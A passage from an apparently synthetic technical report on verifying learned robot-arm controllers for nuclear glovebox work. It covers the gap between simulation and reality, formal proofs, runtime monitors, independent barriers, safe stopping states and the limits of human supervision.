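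The verification team also used model checking. They reduced each state to the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and unsafe zones, then used 5,000 simulated trials to estimate the chances of moving between states. In this simplified model, the vehicle had a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal. The model could misrepresent the neural network's behaviour, and the simulator could misrepresent a real vehicle.

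The formulas need checking too. The paper uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but its printed formulas swap the codes and so require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions.

### Where simulation and reality differ

*Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) describes training directly on real robots as infeasible, partly for safety reasons. But a controller trained in simulation can depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. The examples below use invented numbers for an arm with a reach of 0.8 metres.

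| Difference | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Oil lowers the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2 | Two fingers pressing with 10 newtons each can hold 0.4 kg instead of 1 kg |
| Payload | A can weighs 2 kg more than the software expects | The gripper sags by about 6 mm |
| Cable drag | A cable catches behind the elbow | The arm pulls to one side, by an amount that depends on its earlier movements |
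| Sensor delay | Images arrive 0.1 seconds late while the arm moves at 0.1 m/s | The measured position is 10 mm out of date |
| Worn joint | The shoulder has 0.2 degrees of play | The gripper can shift by about 3 mm |

The sag follows from the motor equation in the report's first section. An extra 2 kilograms at 0.8 metres produces a turning force of about 16 newton-metres. If K₁ is 2,000 newton-metres per radian, the joint settles about 0.008 radians from its planned angle, which moves the gripper by 6 millimetres. Payload, delay and wear together could produce an error of 19 millimetres, almost twice the 10-millimetre position allowance.

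A sleeve often covers an arm in an old glovebox, and its folds may resist some movements more than others. A standard model of the arm would omit this resistance.

One response is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's settings between training attempts. The controller might train with a light, slippery can and no sensor delay, then with a heavy, rough one and a long delay. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this method to train an arm to push a puck to a target. Their best controller trained this way succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, close to its 91% in simulation, while one trained without variation failed every real trial. Pushing a puck is much simpler than removing a pipe from a heap.

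The developers must also think of which conditions to vary. Senczyszyn (2025) reports on a learned controller that had to keep a minimum separation. It succeeded in 100% of baseline runs, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%. The equivalent for a glovebox might be training with a dragging cable. But success with that cable would not show how the controller copes with a disturbance that nobody included.

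Engineers can measure how closely a simulation matches the real arm by sending both the same commands and comparing their paths. They can start with free movements, then add heavy, slippery and awkward objects in a non-radioactive replica. Some tests should use worn joints and delayed images. At a nuclear forum in 2025, Imrie called tests that deliberately make a system fail "invaluable" because they help researchers show that they understand its behaviour.

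Successful hardware tests of simple tasks are becoming easier to find. *RBGA* (2026) describes a controller that was trained in simulation and then grasped a cube using a real arm and a many-jointed hand. An external camera and separate software estimated the cube's position and orientation. A clean cube avoids most of the difficulties in the table, so this is better evidence that simulation training can work than that it would work in a contaminated cell. The force-sensing study adds force-based control to reinforcement learning and reports that this outperformed ordinary methods in simulation and the real world. This could help a glovebox arm respond to contact that its cameras cannot detect.

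### Searching for failures

Random tests may miss a dangerous combination of conditions. If 12 features of a task can each take 10 values, there are 10¹² combinations, and testing them at one a second would take more than 30,000 years. Search software instead uses each result to choose a more dangerous test. For the glovebox window, it could try to minimise

ρ = minₜ(dₜ − 30)

where dₜ is the arm's distance from the window in millimetres at time t. A trial with a small positive ρ is a near miss, so the software makes small changes to the object's position, the payload or the sensor delay and tries again. If ρ becomes negative, it has found a case in which the arm enters the stopping zone.

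Hazard analysis can help to choose the measure. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts a hazard analysis method to reinforcement learning. The method looks for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, even if no part has broken.

Finding a failure in a search proves that the simulated system can fail, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the search may have missed the cases that cause failure. The results also do not give a failure rate, since the software is designed to select unusual cases. Engineers should repeat the worst cases on hardware, in case the failures come from errors in the simulator.

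### What formal analysis can prove

Reachability analysis covers all movements from a range of starting positions at once. Suppose the controller should hold the gripper 40 millimetres from the window. At each step it removes a fifth of the remaining error e, but a disturbance w can move the gripper by up to 1 millimetre either way:

eₙ₊₁ = 0.8eₙ + w

If the gripper starts within 10 millimetres of its target, the error after one step is at most 9 millimetres, and this limit falls towards 5 millimetres with further steps. The gripper can therefore never come closer than 30 millimetres to the window, however many steps it takes, which no finite number of trials could establish.

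The proof depends on the limit on w. If a dragging cable can move the gripper by 3 millimetres at each step, the error can approach 15 millimetres and the gripper can come within about 25 millimetres of the window. Cheruvu (2026) makes the same point about radiation in *A Risk-Informed Qualification Framework for Robotic Remote Shutdown*, a student project at Stanford, whose formal limits do not hold if real sensor faults are correlated over time differently from those in its model. Cheruvu suggests an automated search for the worst patterns of radiation faults, which could test that assumption.

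With a learned controller, the verification software must also calculate every command that the neural network could give for each range of states. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, though the software can rule out many of them together. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size. Those networks had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, whereas a network that takes a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 inputs.

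For an arm, a similar proof might show that the network never commands movement towards the window when the gripper is within 40 millimetres of it. This proof covers one decision at a time. Proving what happens over many decisions also requires a model of the arm, and each approximation can make the calculated range of possible positions wider than the real one. The calculated range may eventually include the window even if the arm could never reach it.

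Published examples are small. *ARCH-COMP22* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of verification tools, includes a double pendulum, which is mechanically similar to a two-joint arm. It has four state variables, and the task lasts about a second. A six-joint arm has 12 variables for its joint angles and speeds alone, before engineers add the object, the cable and the contact forces. Contact forces are especially difficult because they change abruptly when a finger touches or slips.

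Formal analysis is therefore most realistic for a small network that receives measured joint positions and distances, controls free movement and must stay within one clear limit. A team could use ordinary tests for grasping. The proof would not show whether the measured distance to the window was correct.

### General-purpose robot models

Since 2025, much of the interest in learned manipulation has centred on vision-language-action models. These are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pipe in the left tray", and output movements. Developers train them on many tasks and often several types of robot, hoping they will cope with instructions that no engineer prepared for and with unforeseen objects, which are common in decommissioning.

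Most leading models produce a batch of 10 to 50 future actions at a time, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). One widely used model, π₀, runs once every half second. An arm moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 50 millimetres in that time, so if a can slips just after the camera takes its picture, the arm may cross the 30-millimetre stopping zone before the model responds. Many of these models also start from random numbers when they generate a movement, so the same image can lead to different movements. Testers therefore need to repeat each condition several times.

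Tests of models available in 2025 showed that high scores could depend heavily on familiar conditions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in a popular set of simulated tasks. Models that had scored over 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% in the modified test. Some kept making the same grasping movement when an irrelevant object replaced the target. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that modest changes, including to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, could reduce success from 95% to below 30%.

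These results come from simulation, so they do not give an error rate for unfamiliar objects on a real arm, let alone for corroded waste. Newer models may also do better. The results still show why a nuclear team should move the objects between tests. Otherwise, a model that has memorised where the can usually stands may appear to recognise it.

A general-purpose model is also poorly suited to the proofs described above, because it has billions of weights and takes whole images as input. Burn and colleagues consider such models difficult to validate for direct control of safety-critical movements. They suggest using the models to plan tasks, while a simulation checks each proposed movement and a conventional controller carries it out. For example, the model could propose moving the glove before lifting the pipe, and other software would calculate the path. Burn and colleagues have not yet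 validated this conceptual design by experiment, and their own example is dismantling electric-car batteries.

No nuclear operator appears to have publicly proposed a named vision-language-action model for handling radioactive material, but some are interested in robots that could use one. In November 2025, the French nuclear company Orano announced a four-month test of Hoxo, a humanoid robot with built-in AI, at its Melox training school (Orano, 2025). Orano wants the robot to reproduce human movements and work alongside staff in nuclear facilities. Orano does not say in the announcement what type of model controls Hoxo.

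Japan's government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss AI-controlled robots for Fukushima Daiichi, according to *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Candidates include drones to survey buildings and robotic arms to cut and remove pipes. BeABLE, a contractor that remotely dismantled a 120-metre exhaust stack at the plant, is building a factory nearby to develop and test autonomous robots. The factory should open in March 2027, according to *Японская компания создаёт ИИ-роботов для работы в самых опасных зонах АЭС «Фукусима-1»* (2026). Neither report specifies what kind of learned controller the robots would use.

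## Can the system stay safe when the learned part fails?

Neither tests nor proofs can yet rule out a dangerous command from a learned controller, so participants in the 2023 sandbox advised designers to assume that it will fail. The learned component then only proposes movements. Simpler parts, whose behaviour engineers can calculate or test thoroughly, control whether the arm carries out a movement and limit the damage if it is the wrong one. This division is one form of the system design that ONR now thinks may be enough in some applications.

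The simpler parts are usually easier to verify when they contain less software. A steel wall contains none, while a monitor may need a camera, a computer and thousands of lines of code.

### A containment that the arm cannot break

According to ONR and the Environment Agency, the key engineering change for autonomous glovebox work would be to replace the glovebox with a containment that withstands the arm's forces in every postulated fault. A "postulated" fault is one that the designers have thought of and whose effect they have calculated.

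The largest force may be well above what the arm exerts in normal work. A joint with turning force τ pushes at a distance L from its axis with

F = τ/L

so a shoulder joint that produces 160 newton-metres pushes with 200 newtons at a reach of 0.8 metres, but with 800 newtons when the arm folds and the gripper is only 0.2 metres away. An elbow that is almost straight can push harder still, in the same way as a car jack. Momentum adds to the force, and a sharp tool concentrates it. A tip of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure of a flat gripper that spreads the same force over a square centimetre.

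The windows, seals and transfer openings must also withstand the worst combination. Rubber gloves would be the weak point, so such an enclosure would probably have hard covers over its glove ports or no gloves.

A strong enclosure works no matter how often the controller errs, without having to detect anything. But it only prevents leaks through the wall. Inside, the arm could still crush a packet, put waste in the wrong container or push fissile material together. The enclosure may also have to withstand more force than the arm's motors can produce, since an aerosol can might burst in the gripper.

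Designers of a new plant can choose walls strong enough to withstand the arm. Sellafield's 50 automated plutonium gloveboxes are new equipment, though the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority does not say whether the forces a faulty arm could exert influenced their design. Strengthening an old glovebox is harder because its walls and seals may have weakened by an unknown amount, and the work could open the containment. ONR and the Environment Agency warn that some monitoring and backup controls may be practical only in new designs. They do not assess retrofitting the stronger containment, which looks harder than adding a sensor.

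Retrofits so far have adapted the arm to the glovebox. In 2023, Sellafield Ltd showed that engineers could add a Kinova robot arm, in a containment sleeve, to an existing glovebox. The containment stayed intact in the later trials reported in Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up*, but success in normal work does not show that the glovebox walls would survive the arm's full force.

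*The requirements and implementation of dynamically-deployed robotic systems*, an American thesis, describes inserting two robot arms, each able to carry 5 kilograms, through glove ports. It demonstrates collision detection, but lists cramped spaces, fixed surroundings and difficult maintenance among the problems of automating a glovebox.

### Weaker arms, mechanical stops and empty rooms

A site that cannot strengthen the wall can choose a weaker arm, as long as the arm can still lift the objects it needs to. Wallwork and Ross (2019), in *Robotics Safety Philosophy*, describe a glovebox arm under development for AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The arm can carry 14 kilograms, so it must be able to push upwards with at least 137 newtons. The earlier window example allowed only 100 newtons, a limit that would reduce the load to about 10 kilograms. When an arm pushes downwards,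 its own weight can add to the force.

Mechanical stops are solid blocks that prevent a joint from turning past a set angle. They need no power, and a technician can inspect them. However, the gripper's position depends on all the joints together, so blocks that keep it away from a window in every posture may also put much of the glovebox out of reach. Mechanical stops also cannot protect a loose can that is in a different place each day.

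Wallwork and Ross treat mechanical stops, force sensors, speed limits and software limits on the joints as defence in depth, meaning extra layers behind the main protection. The main safety function is to keep the room empty during remote operation, and the potential controls they list for it include interlocks and room sensors. For a worker beside the glovebox, they estimate a dose of 20 to 350 millisieverts from breathing in a release, or 18,800 if the containment explodes. They consider neither hazard applicable to a remote operator. A criticality accident would give the remote operator about 100 millisieverts, compared with 11.3 million beside the glovebox. They assume in these estimates that no other protection works.

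AWE's arm had no automation, but keeping people out of the room would protect them just as well from an arm with a learned controller. It would not protect the environment, and people may still have to enter for set-up and maintenance, so Wallwork and Ross want designers to plan for those jobs from the start.

### Speed and force limits

An electronic limiter needs a sensor and a way to apply the brakes. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to detect a fault, and the brakes then slow the arm at 2 metres per second squared. The formula from the window example, d = vt + v²/2a, gives these distances:

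| Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 10 mm | 3 mm | 13 mm |
| 0.25 m/s | 25 mm | 16 mm | 41 mm |
| 0.5 m/s | 50 mm | 63 mm | 113 mm |
| 1 m/s | 100 mm | 250 mm | 350 mm |

Increasing the arm's speed from 0.25 to 1 metre per second makes its stopping distance more than eight times as long. Halving the detection delay would shorten that distance by almost a third at the lower speed, but by only a seventh at the higher one. Stronger brakes or a lower speed limit would therefore help a fast arm more than a quicker sensor would.

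A single limit that is low enough beside the window makes the arm slow everywhere. If the limiter can measure the distance s to the nearest obstacle, it can instead allow a speed of

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

which is 0.29 metres per second at 50 millimetres and 0.72 at 200 millimetres. The arm finishes sooner, but its safety now depends on the distance measurement.

A force limiter acts only after contact. With the window stiffness and arm mass in the earlier example, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second exerts 100 newtons on the glass about 4 milliseconds after touching it, and its momentum then raises the force to a peak of about 250 newtons. The impact would be over before a limiter with a delay of 0.1 seconds acted, so the glovebox also needs a speed limit. The force limiter could still stop the arm from leaning on the glass afterwards.

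### Checking each movement

Participants in the sandbox suggested breaking a task into small movements and having a system without AI confirm the direction and length of each one. For a flat window, the check can be simple. If the gripper is x millimetres away and the learned component proposes to move it δ millimetres closer, the check allows the movement only if

x − δ ≥ d + e

where d is the stopping distance and e is the possible error in position. At 0.25 metres per second with a 10-millimetre error, the limit is 51 millimetres. A gripper that is 90 millimetres away may move 30 millimetres closer, but the check refuses a second movement of the same length. The elbow and any object in the gripper need the same check, because they may reach the window first.

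Engineers can test this arithmetic thoroughly, but the map of obstacles is harder to verify because it includes loose objects, which move, as well as walls, which can be measured once. If the same learned vision system supplies positions to both the controller and the check, both may fail to account for a can that the system misses.

Conventional software can often check a movement that it could not have found, for example by simulating it on a digital twin (a computer model of the arm and its surroundings). Adelard notes that AI may be justifiable in such cases even with a high failure rate. A component that proposes nine bad grasps for every good one would waste time, but a reliable check would stop the robot from carrying out the bad ones. However, a check on the twin cannot detect a collision with a cable that is missing from the model.

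### Adelard's monitor architecture

Some faults appear only while the arm is moving. Adelard's 2026 report describes three kinds of monitor, illustrated here with glovebox examples that are not Adelard's:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are within the permitted range | A light meter confirms that the lamps are on | Simple limits may not describe every unsuitable image |
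| Health | The learned component's internal state | Software pauses when a confidence value falls | The value usually comes from the component under suspicion |
| Behaviour | Outputs and effects against fixed limits | A switch detects an arm too close to the window | A wrong action may stay within the limits |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on software meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It may be easier to install extra lighting and monitor the brightness than to determine whether each image resembles the training data.

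The architecture also defines a safe region, where the system meets its safety requirements, and an effective region, where specifications and tests indicate that it does its job. The operating envelope should lie inside both. If a lamp fails while the arm is far from every wall, the arm may still be safe even though its vision no longer works well enough to choose a grasp. Monitors should intervene when the system leaves either region. The system may recover by itself from smaller disturbances that don't push it out of either one.

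These boundaries are hard to draw for a learned component because it may fail on inputs between those tested. Tighter limits make monitoring easier but remove some of the flexibility that motivated using AI. For a fully autonomous system, Adelard expects monitors mainly to react to unsafe states, because nobody can identify every safe sequence of actions in advance. Such a reaction may come in time to stop an arm approaching a window, but too late to save a can that the arm has already cut. Adelard calls for more research into what these monitors must do.

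### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a working example of a separate safety program, built for a four-wheeled inspection robot. The robot's software ran on ROS, a widely used system for connecting the parts of a robot. Its navigation was conventional, and the work did not test a learned controller or a manipulator.

The only rule the safety program enforced was that the robot had to stop immediately if it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The program read distances from a laser scanner and sent a stop message when the shortest one fell below the limit. A second program, between the navigation software and the wheels, then replaced the speed command with zero.

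The team used model checking to verify the safety program's decisions. The property they proved was

G(too close → F stopped)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Whenever the program registers that the robot is too close, it must at some point register that the robot has stopped. The proof sets no deadline, so it does not establish that the robot stops immediately. It also assumes that the distance information is correct. In the printed code, the program records "stopped" after sending the command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped.

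A second proof showed that the override always turns a stop request into a zero-speed command and passes other commands through unchanged. The team proved this for a model of the override written in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but the robot ran a Python version. The paper's text and the model also differ on how the robot restarts. In the text, the robot moves again when stop messages cease, while the model requires an explicit message to cancel the stop.

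Benjumea and colleagues tested the system in a simulated nuclear waste store and on the real robot among cones and barrels in a laboratory. They moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The real robot stopped each time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but Benjumea and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so we can't estimate a failure rate. With the delay and braking in the table above, a robot would have to travel slower than about 0.29 metres per second to stop within 5 centimetres.

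The navigation and safety programs shared a laser scanner and a computer. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should separate them and have redundant sensors. The published design stops the robot by sending it a message, so a broken connection could look the same as a clear path. A safer design would send a regular "all clear" signal and stop the robot whenever it ceased.

### What two barriers can achieve

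Suppose a learned controller issues ten dangerous commands a year, and the site will accept one breach of containment in 1,000 years. The protection can fail with a probability of at most

0.001 / 10 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 demands. A single barrier would have to meet the standard for Class 1 equipment. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 demands would also meet the target if they failed independently, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

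Now suppose both barriers use the same power supply, and it disables them together in one demand in 1,000. If c is the probability of this shared failure, and p₁ and p₂ are the barriers' separate failure probabilities, the total is approximately

P = c + p₁p₂ = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

With ten demands a year, this gives one breach about every 91 years. Even if the barriers never failed separately, power supply failures alone would still allow one breach a century.

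A shared camera can be worse, because the same fault may cause the dangerous command and disable the protection. If the picture freezes, the controller may keep moving the arm towards a window that appears to stay at the same distance. A monitor using that picture would detect nothing wrong. If one of the ten dangerous commands each year comes from a frozen picture and both barriers depend on the camera, the expected rate is about one breach a year. If one barrier uses a separate sensor, the rate falls to

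1 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0109

or one breach in about 92 years, which still misses the target.

Brakes that grip when the power fails, like those on TEPCO's arm, can stop the robot. A simple program can check that each camera image has a new time stamp. Wallwork and Ross expect separate control and safety circuits to be a key factor in AWE's choice of robot.

Barriers can also fail together for less obvious reasons, such as an inaccurate drawing of the glovebox or a technician calibrating both sensors wrongly. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest several sources of diversity, including different AI systems, digital twins and conventional equipment. Two neural networks trained on the same images may miss the same object, so a contact switch would probably add more independence than a second network.

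The budget also depends on ten commands a year, which is an invented figure. If the true number were 100, the protection would have to be ten times as reliable. This is another reason to prefer containment that the arm cannot break, since the wall's strength does not depend on how often the controller fails.

### When stopping is not safe

ONR and the Environment Agency want a system to enter a safe state automatically if an AI component fails, and to give the operator enough time to make an informed decision. If a robot arm is holding nothing and has clear space around it, applying the brakes may be enough.

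Braking the joints does not necessarily prevent the robot from dropping its load. If the gripper opens when it loses power, a 10-kilogram object half a metre above the floor lands with about 49 joules of energy. The same object moving at 0.1 metres per second has only 0.05 joules, so stopping could do far more damage than the movement. A spring that keeps the gripper closed would prevent the drop, but it might keep crushing a fragile container.

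If an arm stops while holding hot metal beside a rubber glove, the metal may heat the glove until it fails. Putting the metal on a heat-resistant stand before stopping would be safer. A half-cut pipe may sag, trap the blade or spring away when the last strip breaks, so the cutter should usually stop while the arm continues to support the pipe.

Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each stage of the task. If reaching that state involves lowering a load or moving away, a conventional program must control the movement, because the learned controller may be what failed. The program could retrace the last few recorded joint positions, because that path was clear moments earlier. But the arm may no longer fit through it if it has since picked up a long pipe. Retracing also needs working motors and joint sensors, so the brakes remain the last resort.

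Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that even their wheeled robot might stop in a dangerous place, and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states and recovery procedures. In 2019, Wallwork and Ross still left the question of whether a fail-safe design was viable to future work.

### Needless stops and undetected hazards

A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the arm stops needlessly about once every three hours. Each stop may leave an object hanging from the gripper, and frequent stops may tempt staff to relax the limits.

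Voting can reduce false alarms. If three sensors each give a false alarm in 1% of checks, and the arm stops only when at least two raise an alarm, the rate falls to about 0.03%, provided the sensors' errors are independent. Stopping when any one sensor does would catch more real hazards but increase the false-alarm rate to almost 3%.

It is often better to keep the arm away from the limit in the first place. In the Safe-ROS simulation, the robot stopped so often that the team adjusted its navigation software to avoid routes through unsafe areas, but the safety program still had to stop it several times. Mulvana and colleagues also prioritized preventing a hazardous situation over protecting against its effects.

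A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because it does not measure the hazard. A distance sensor cannot detect that a gripper is crushing a packet, a camera cannot recognise reactive metal in sludge, and a gamma detector cannot detect an aerosol can. Air monitors and temperature sensors may detect the effects, but possibly too late to prevent harm.

Some of these hazards need protection that works without detecting the dangerous moment. For example, filling the glovebox with an inert gas can prevent many fires. Limiting the fissile material in the glovebox can prevent criticality however the arm arranges it, if engineers set the limit low enough for the worst shape and any moderator. This protection depends on measuring the material correctly before it enters.

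## What can human oversight contribute, and where does it fall short?

A person watching the cameras may notice a crushed packet that a distance sensor cannot detect, so it is tempting to count the operator as one more layer of protection. Adelard warns that adding a person is not enough. Supervision works only if the operator can recognise that something is wrong and bring the system to a safe state in time. Whether that is possible depends on the person's role:

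| Role | What the person needs to know | Time available | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm | Distances, contact forces and views from several angles | Usually as long as the person wants | Control of speed and path |
| Sharing control | Which movements and forces come from the software | Fractions of a second | Switch off the assistance |
| Approving each plan | The target, grip, path and any hidden areas | As long as the arm can safely wait | Reject the plan |
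| Watching and stopping | Where the arm is and where it will go next | Often less than a second | Stop the arm at once |
| Sampling results afterwards | The item, its radiation readings and its record | Until the container leaves the site | Hold the container and suspend the software |
| Recovering from faults | What failed, what the gripper holds and which sensors still work | Depends on how stable the safe state is | Choose between restarting, steering by hand and sending people in |

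Shared control can confuse the operator in a way the other roles do not. In the 2023 sandbox's version, the software pushes back through the hand controls, so an obstacle it wrongly detects may feel like a real one. A display could show which forces the arm measured and which the software added. The operator should also be able to switch off the assistance without switching off the arm's force limit.

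### Watching a moving arm

Suppose a learned controller moves an arm at 0.25 metres per second and turns it towards a window. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the stop button, the arm travels

0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 metres

or 375 millimetres, before the brakes receive the command. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds 16 millimetres, for a total of 391. That is nearly half the reach of an 0.8-metre arm and 13 times the 30-millimetre stopping zone in the earlier glovebox example. If the video is 0.3 seconds late, the arm travels another 75 millimetres.

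The 1.5-second response time is illustrative, but a quicker operator would not solve the problem. Even a half-second response allows 125 millimetres of travel before braking. To stay within the 30-millimetre zone during a 1.5-second response, the arm would have to move at about 20 millimetres per second. It would then take 40 seconds to cross a distance it could otherwise cover in about three.

Showing the planned path on a screen can give the operator more warning, provided the software plans the path in advance and keeps to it. A controller that chooses one small movement at a time offers little to display. Adelard also points out that an autonomous system may begin a good plan with a move that looks like a failure. Stopping the arm at every odd movement will therefore interrupt good work, but if the operator waits to see what happens, the stop may come too late.

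Automatic stops and physical limits should handle sudden collisions. A human observer is more useful against harm that develops slowly, such as dust building up on the glovebox floor or a half-cut pipe sagging.

Self-driving cars show the risk of relying on a person to take over. In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for not doing enough to prevent such inattention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

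Adelard uses the term "liability sink" for a person whom an organisation puts in the loop to carry responsibility for the AI's mistakes, even when those mistakes are hard to spot or explain. A glovebox operator who has only 1.5 seconds to press a stop button could become one, although the licensee would remain legally accountable.

### Approving a grasp or checking a label

An arm that waits for approval gives the operator time to think. When the gripper is empty, the only drawback of a ten-second pause is the delay. Pausing ten seconds for each of 400 items in a shift adds up to about 67 minutes.

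Extra time does not help if the operator has the same incomplete view as the software, for example when a cable is hidden from every camera. The approval screen should therefore mark the parts of the scene that no camera covers, and show the item's radiation reading beside the picture. After approval, the software should check that nothing has moved before it starts the arm.

A person can check a waste label later, as long as the container is still open and on site. Reviewing a sample of results takes less work than approving every one, but the number of errors found depends on which results are sampled. In the weld-inspection proposal in ONR's second sandbox, software would sort X-ray images into those with unacceptable defects and those it clears. A radiographer would review every image in the first group, but only periodically review the cleared ones. Any defects the software missed would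 be among the cleared images. If it missed ten and the radiographer examined a random 5% of the cleared images, they would find 0.5 of them on average.

Sampling waste labels has the same limit. If 0.2% of the items labelled LLW are really ILW, a random sample of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is better at revealing a sudden rise in errors. If the error rate rose to 5%, for example after a lamp failed, a sample of the same size would have over a 99% chance of including at least one mislabelled item.

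### What happened when people steered the robots

Operators can struggle even when they have full control of a robot. KHG, the emergency-response organisation that the German nuclear industry set up in 1977, uses remotely controlled robots. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day KHG exercise in Karlsruhe in which robotics researchers trained as operators. None of KHG's robots had any autonomous functions.

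The main robot, Telemax, had wheels, flippers for climbing, four cameras and a six-jointed arm. In a warm-up mission, the trainees drove it out of a crowded warehouse and into a dimly lit gazebo, where they had to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and release a tiny steel ball at the top.

The second mission simulated a nuclear emergency. The trainee had to catch a door handle with a wire loop on the arm, then reverse the robot while moving the arm to pull the door open. Inside, the trainee had to find a mock radioactive object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container, close the lid and drive out. A second robot, with its own operator, followed Telemax to provide an outside view.

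This mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed extra help, and a team member standing in the task area had to guide the operator to get the robot out safely, which would not be possible in a dangerously radioactive room. Under stress, the trainees made many unnecessary movements, and their fatigue increased sharply as the mission went on.

Chiou and colleagues identify two sources of difficulty. The operator had to see through narrow, lagging and sometimes dim camera views, and had to control a robot with many moving parts. Better cameras would help with the first problem, but the operator would still have to coordinate the wheels, flippers and arm by hand.

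The team gathered informal evidence (notes, photographs, videos and conversations) and avoided formal measurements so as not to disrupt the exercise. They did not test delay, lighting and camera angle separately, so the exercise cannot show how much each one mattered. The operators were trainees, and KHG's professionals may do much better.

In laboratory experiments, Sheridan and Ferrell (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, 1963) found that people steering a simple manipulator with a delay of a second or more tended to make a small movement, then stop and wait to see the result. If a task takes 60 such movements, a one-second delay adds about a minute. Operators in a nearby control room should have much shorter delays, but a late image can still make them push too far before they see contact.

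Poor depth cues cause a similar problem. In a single flat image, a small can close to the camera may look the same as a large one further away, and the gripper may appear to be touching the can when it is still several centimetres short. KHG's second robot helps by showing the gap from the side, but it adds another machine to steer and another picture to interpret.

### Variable autonomy and guessing what the operator wants

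Chiou and colleagues propose variable autonomy as a remedy. The robot could drive itself in a safe area while the operator studies the room, and the operator could take over for a delicate movement or when something unexpected happens. KHG's professional operators told the team that they wanted autonomy introduced carefully and gradually.

The exercise gives good reason to help operators, but it did not test variable autonomy as a way of doing so. Chiou and Stolkin had already published research on variable autonomy, so they were not neutral judges of it. A fair test would have the same operators do the door-and-container mission with and without the assistance, and compare completion times, errors, workload and requests for help.

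Switching control also creates new ways to fail. If the software hands over because it cannot interpret the scene, the operator has to take over the arm at the hardest moment. The operator may also think the software is still braking after it has given up control. A safer handover would stop the arm, show what it is holding and wait for the operator to confirm that they have taken over.

To help without being asked, the software has to work out what the operator is trying to do. *Towards Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Manipulation Operator Intention Detection from Force Data* (Alharthi, Tokatli and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to do this using force, position and speed data from the joints of a glovebox arm. It needs no camera, which is an advantage where radiation damages cameras. The idea is that once the software recognises the task, it could finish it or bring in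 a second arm to help.

One operator recorded 20 examples of each of six tasks, such as bringing an object into the glovebox and picking up a radiation sensor. In a separate test, six operators each scanned a grid four times with the sensor. The reported F1 score was 89% for recognising the task and 86% for forecasting it over five seconds. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

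The scores are promising, but the datasets are small. Only one operator did the six tasks, so the network may have learned that person's habits. The operator also started and stopped a separate recording for each task, whereas in real work nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins. A wrong guess is a nuisance if the software only offers to help, but it could be dangerous if the software starts moving a second arm.

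In *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) tested a method that does not need a list of possible goals. While the operator drives, the software estimates which area they are heading for. The arm then scans that area for about 35 seconds. The software uses the gripper's movement, the objects' appearance and whether the gripper could hold them to predict which object the operator will pick up.

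Five people each completed five variants of a task in a simulated warehouse. In trials where the shape of the objects limited what the gripper could hold, the method reached a confident prediction with a median of 23.6 seconds remaining, against 7.8 for the method it was compared with. However, Contreras and colleagues ran the predictions on recordings afterwards, so the robot never acted on them. People may steer differently when the robot responds to its predictions, and the software would then have to interpret movements that its help had changed.

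### Automation bias and loss of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Some of the best-known evidence comes from outside the nuclear industry. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. The aid was usually right but did not report six events that the instruments showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for students with it.

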